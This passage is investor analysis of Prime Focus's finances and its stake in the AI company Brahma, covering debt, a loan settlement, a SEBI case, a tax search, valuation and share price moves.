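The 89% fall in half-year profit looks worse than it was. According to Prime Focus, the June 2025 quarter included an unrealised exchange gain of Rs 146 crore, which came from restating foreign debt at a new exchange rate and brought in no cash. This equalled most of that half-year's Rs 170 crore profit. The exchange gain in the June 2026 quarter was only Rs 12 crore. Settling an old loan dispute also reduced this year's profit by Rs 73 crore.

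The fall in operating cash flow is harder to dismiss, because unrealised exchange gains don't affect it. Its significance depends largely on how the group recorded the Rs 408 crore loan settlement. If all of it counted as an operating payment, the rest of the business brought in about Rs 402 crore, up from the year before. If the group recorded it as a debt repayment, operations themselves used slightly more cash than they produced. The notes to the cash flow statement should show which treatment the group used.

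### Debt, and the cost of the film

Prime Focus's borrowings rose from Rs 4,941 crore in March to Rs 5,173 crore (about $540 million) at the end of September, but the short-term share fell from 98% to 31%.

Even so, the remaining short-term debt of Rs 1,613 crore was 11 times the group's cash. Banks often renew such loans, but the group depends on them to do so.

The group earned Rs 369 crore before finance costs and tax in the half-year, 1.5 times its finance costs. If those earnings had been one-third lower, it would have made no profit before tax.

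*Ramayana* adds to the risk. In August, Prime Focus's board approved a guarantee of up to Rs 200 crore for a bank loan to a DNEG subsidiary. The loan would help pay for the first film. If the subsidiary couldn't repay it, Prime Focus would have to, up to the guaranteed amount.

The film took about Rs 1,483 crore worldwide in its first 13 days, NDTV Profit reported. Mint puts the reported production budget for the two parts at more than Rs 4,000 crore. Cinemas and distributors often keep around half of ticket sales, which would leave the producers with roughly Rs 740 crore from those 13 days. The producers can also sell streaming and television rights, and some of the budget belongs to the second part, so it's too early to call the film a loss. But Prime Focus could have to write down part of its investment if later income is lower than expected. The group's own share of the budget matters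 more here than the box office total.

### The Rs 408 crore loan settlement

The loan dispute put Prime Focus into insolvency proceedings for six days in May 2026. The dispute stemmed from Prime Focus's 2015 purchase of a film services business from Reliance MediaWorks. Under that deal, Prime Focus agreed to take on up to Rs 200 crore of debt if the seller transferred certain studios and related assets. In 2019, Prime Focus signed a loan agreement for the same amount with Raspalfa Services.

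Prime Focus sets out what followed:

- In July 2023 Prime Focus filed a suit in the High Court. A month later Raspalfa asked India's company law tribunal to start insolvency proceedings, claiming Rs 353.8 crore.
- On 6 May 2026 the tribunal agreed. On 12 May an appeal tribunal suspended the order and told Prime Focus to deposit the full amount claimed.
- On 1 July the two companies agreed to settle for Rs 408 crore. The appeal tribunal approved the agreement on 10 July, cancelled the original order and closed the case.
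- Prime Focus withdrew its own suit on 4 August and says that nothing remains in dispute.

Prime Focus had already set aside the Rs 353.8 crore by March, so the settlement reduced this year's profit by much less than its full cost. The company also deposited the money when the court asked, which suggests the proceedings arose from a dispute over the debt rather than an inability to pay.

Insolvency proceedings against Prime Focus could have been serious for Brahma. In an Indian insolvency, an administrator normally takes over from the board. The administrator would have controlled Prime Focus's shares in DNEG, and through them most of the votes in Brahma.

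### The plan to raise up to Rs 3,000 crore

Prime Focus's board approved a plan in September to raise up to Rs 3,000 crore, about $313 million, by selling shares, debt or securities that convert into shares. Business Standard's *Prime Focus gains as board clears Rs 3,000-cr fundraising plan* (2026) lists several possible methods, including a sale to large institutions and an offer to existing shareholders. Shareholders approved the plan on 30 September. The approval only permits Prime Focus to raise money, and the company does not appear to have used it by early December.

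The full amount would cover 58% of the group's borrowings. If Prime Focus raised all of it by selling shares at Rs 270, the price in mid-November, it would issue about 111 million shares. The stakes of existing shareholders who bought none would shrink by about an eighth. A2R, the promoters' holding company, would lose its majority, with its stake falling from about 53% to 46%.

The plan is mostly good for Brahma investors, because a parent with less debt has less need to sell its Brahma shares or press Brahma for cash. Prime Focus's small shareholders would have a smaller indirect claim on Brahma.

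### The regulator's closed case

SEBI's *Adjudication Order in the matter of Prime Focus Limited* (2026), dated 16 June, ended a case about two business sales within the group. VCCircle's *Affirma-backed Prime Focus gets clean chit from SEBI in accounting case* (2026) describes both. In October 2019, Prime Focus agreed to sell its visual effects division to an indirect subsidiary for Rs 273 crore. In the year to March 2022, it transferred its post-production services to another group company and received Rs 250 crore after adjustments.

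When a parent sells a business to its own subsidiary, the parent's standalone accounts can show a profit. The group accounts must remove that profit, because the group has sold nothing to an outsider. SEBI had alleged that the accounting for the two sales inflated profits and net worth and so misled investors. SEBI's investigators said the second sale had raised Prime Focus's profit for the year from Rs 40.5 crore to Rs 290.7 crore.

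The SEBI officer who decided the case found the allegations not established. Business Standard's *Prime Focus hits the roof after SEBI closes adjudication proceedings* (2026) summarises the reasons:

- The accounting provisions that SEBI had cited applied to the buyer of a business, and Prime Focus was the seller.
- Prime Focus had used the correct treatment in its standalone accounts.
- There was no evidence that the gains stayed in the group accounts after the required eliminations.

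The charges against the promoters, directors, audit committee members and finance chief depended on the main allegations, so they failed too.

The investigators had also objected that Prime Focus received 79% of the sale money only after their inquiry began. According to VCCircle, the officer noted that nobody had alleged that the group made the payments by moving the same money in a circle, and did not treat the late payment as proof of a violation.

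The order removes a doubt about the parent's past accounts. It was about how Prime Focus recorded the two earlier sales, not whether their prices were fair, and it doesn't cover the later sales of the CLEAR business. An investor in Brahma still needs to check the prices of the CLEAR sales.

### The tax search

Income tax officials searched some Prime Focus offices and some directors' homes from 7 to 14 October 2026 and seized some electronic records. Unnamed sources told The Free Press Journal that the search concerned payments sent abroad, and that officials also visited the offices of the company's auditor (*I-T Searches Ramayana Production Firm Prime Focus & Associates Over Foreign Remittances*, 2026). The newspaper added that no official statement had established any wrongdoing.

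Prime Focus said on the first day of the search that the tax department had not told it of any finding, demand or alleged violation, according to Business Today's *Prime Focus shares tank nearly 10% on I T raids*. It also said it was cooperating and that the search had not affected its operations. Mint reported that the company still had not received any order, demand or show-cause notice (a formal request to explain why the authorities should not act) when its board approved the September results in mid-November. The company saw no need to adjust its accounts.

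Neither the company nor the tax department appears to have announced anything further by early December. The department uses searches to collect evidence, and a search can end without a tax demand. About 92% of the group's revenue comes from outside India, so large cross-border payments are normal for its business.

Reviews of seized records can take many months, so Multiples may well have to complete its investment before knowing the outcome. Investors often protect themselves with an indemnity, a promise by the company or its owner to cover tax bills from earlier years. That would be most useful for Brahma's Indian company, which has belonged to the group since long before the Brahma name existed.

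### Comparing the Brahma stake with Prime Focus's market value

At Rs 308.55 a share, Prime Focus was worth roughly Rs 24,000 crore on 7 September, about two weeks before the Brahma announcement. That is $2.5 billion at 95.8 rupees to the dollar, the rate implied by Business Today's figure of Rs 1,437 crore for the $150 million round. The outdated rate of 83.5 gives almost $2.9 billion, so a dollar figure near that probably needs correcting.

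The reported 65.67% stake in Brahma is worth $1.31 billion at the headline $2 billion valuation, but Prime Focus's share is worth less if DNEG holds that stake.

In August, Prime Focus listed three holdings in DNEG S.à r.l. totaling 92.21%, and DNEG's 90.20% stake in Brahma AI Holdings. Multiplying the two gives Prime Focus an 83.2% share of Brahma before the deal. NDTV Profit puts Prime Focus's voting rights at 89.27%, a figure that can't have been adjusted for DNEG's outside shareholders.

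This isn't conclusive, because the 65.67% is an economic interest, and a company that controls DNEG can direct all the votes DNEG holds but is entitled to only part of DNEG's profits. But Prime Focus also reports DNEG's stake in the Indian company without reducing it to reflect Prime Focus's partial share of DNEG, so the 65.67% is most likely DNEG's stake.

| How to read the 65.67% | Prime Focus's share of Brahma | Value at $2 billion | As a share of Prime Focus's market value |
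| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Already allows for DNEG's outside shareholders | 65.7% | $1.31 billion | 53% |
| Does not, and Prime Focus owns 92.21% of DNEG | 60.6% | $1.21 billion | 48% |
| Does not, and Prime Focus owns 88.29% of DNEG | 58.0% | $1.16 billion | 46% |

The 88.29% figure comes from the group's sustainability report for the year to March 2026. Prime Focus' *Corporate Structure* gives 92.54%, counting shares that options and similar rights could create. That is much closer to the figure in the August filing, so the middle row is the best estimate, though the company should explain the difference.

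If the Brahma stake is worth $1.21 billion, the stock market valued the rest of the group at about $1.3 billion, or roughly $1.8 billion including its net debt in September. That is about 12 times the group's yearly earnings before finance costs, tax and depreciation, if the second half matches the first. That would be expensive for a visual effects business with uneven profits. So the market was not clearly valuing Brahma at less than $2 billion, although some of the share price probably reflected hopes for *Ramayana*.

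### How the shares moved

| Date in 2026 | Share price | What had happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 17 June | Rs 245.85 | SEBI closed its case the day before |
| 7 September | Rs 308.55 | Board approved the Rs 3,000 crore plan |
| 6 October | Rs 293.20 | Two weeks after the Brahma announcement |
| 7 October | Rs 285.05 | Tax search began |
| 4 November | Rs 306.05 | Day before *Ramayana* opened |
| 13 November | Rs 270.00 | Last close before the September results |
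| 18 November | Rs 276.45 | After the results |

The June and September prices are intraday. NDTV Profit dates the last price 8 November, but that was a Sunday, and the article's other figures suggest 18 November.

Two weeks after the Brahma announcement, Prime Focus's shares were about 5% lower than on 7 September. They may have jumped on the news and then fallen back. But a muted reaction would make sense even if investors believed the $2 billion valuation. DNEG's stake was already worth $1.28 billion at the 2025 valuation, so the new price added only about 3% to it. Prime Focus was also giving up control.

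On 7 October the shares fell nearly 10% at one point but closed 2.8% lower. They then recovered and rose 13% in the two weeks before *Ramayana* opened, according to Mint. By 13 November they were 12% below their pre-release price. Mint suggests that some investors were taking profits after a long rise, and notes that the wider entertainment sector also fell on release day.

Brahma's effect on these moves can't be cleanly separated from the film's. *Ramayana* is a large investment for the group and the most public test of Brahma's dubbing, so a bad review could lower an investor's opinion of both. The tax search, the possible share issue and the fall in AI shares also came within the same few weeks. Comparing the move on 23 September with that of other Indian media shares that day would give the cleanest measure of how investors saw the Brahma deal.

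### Which of the parent's problems could reach Brahma

A subsidiary isn't automatically liable for its parent's debts. Lenders to Prime Focus or DNEG could claim Brahma's assets only if a Brahma company had guaranteed the loans or pledged property as security. The group refinanced much of its debt in 2026, while it still controlled Brahma, so a buyer should ask for a list of any such guarantees and pledges and for proof that the lenders will release them.

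DNEG may also have pledged its Brahma shares as collateral for its loans. If it then failed to repay them, its lenders could take or sell the largest stake in Brahma. Brahma wouldn't owe the lenders anything, but a forced sale could lower the value of everyone else's shares.

The companies' business dealings are harder to separate. If DNEG had to cut spending, it might buy less from Brahma or pay late. Prime Focus could ask the Indian company to repay its loan, and DNEG could press for the $90 million due from the transfer of that company to Brahma AI Holdings if Brahma hasn't paid. Brahma would also need contracts that let it keep using DNEG's technology if DNEG were sold or became insolvent.

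Brahma's own board, which Raj mentioned, can refuse a bad deal with its parent, Prime Focus, if enough of its directors are independent of the group. Once the $150 million arrives, Brahma could also pay staff and suppliers without help from Prime Focus. An administrator or new owner who took over Prime Focus could no longer control Brahma after Prime Focus's votes are cut to 24.99%, but that cut takes effect only when the preference shares convert.
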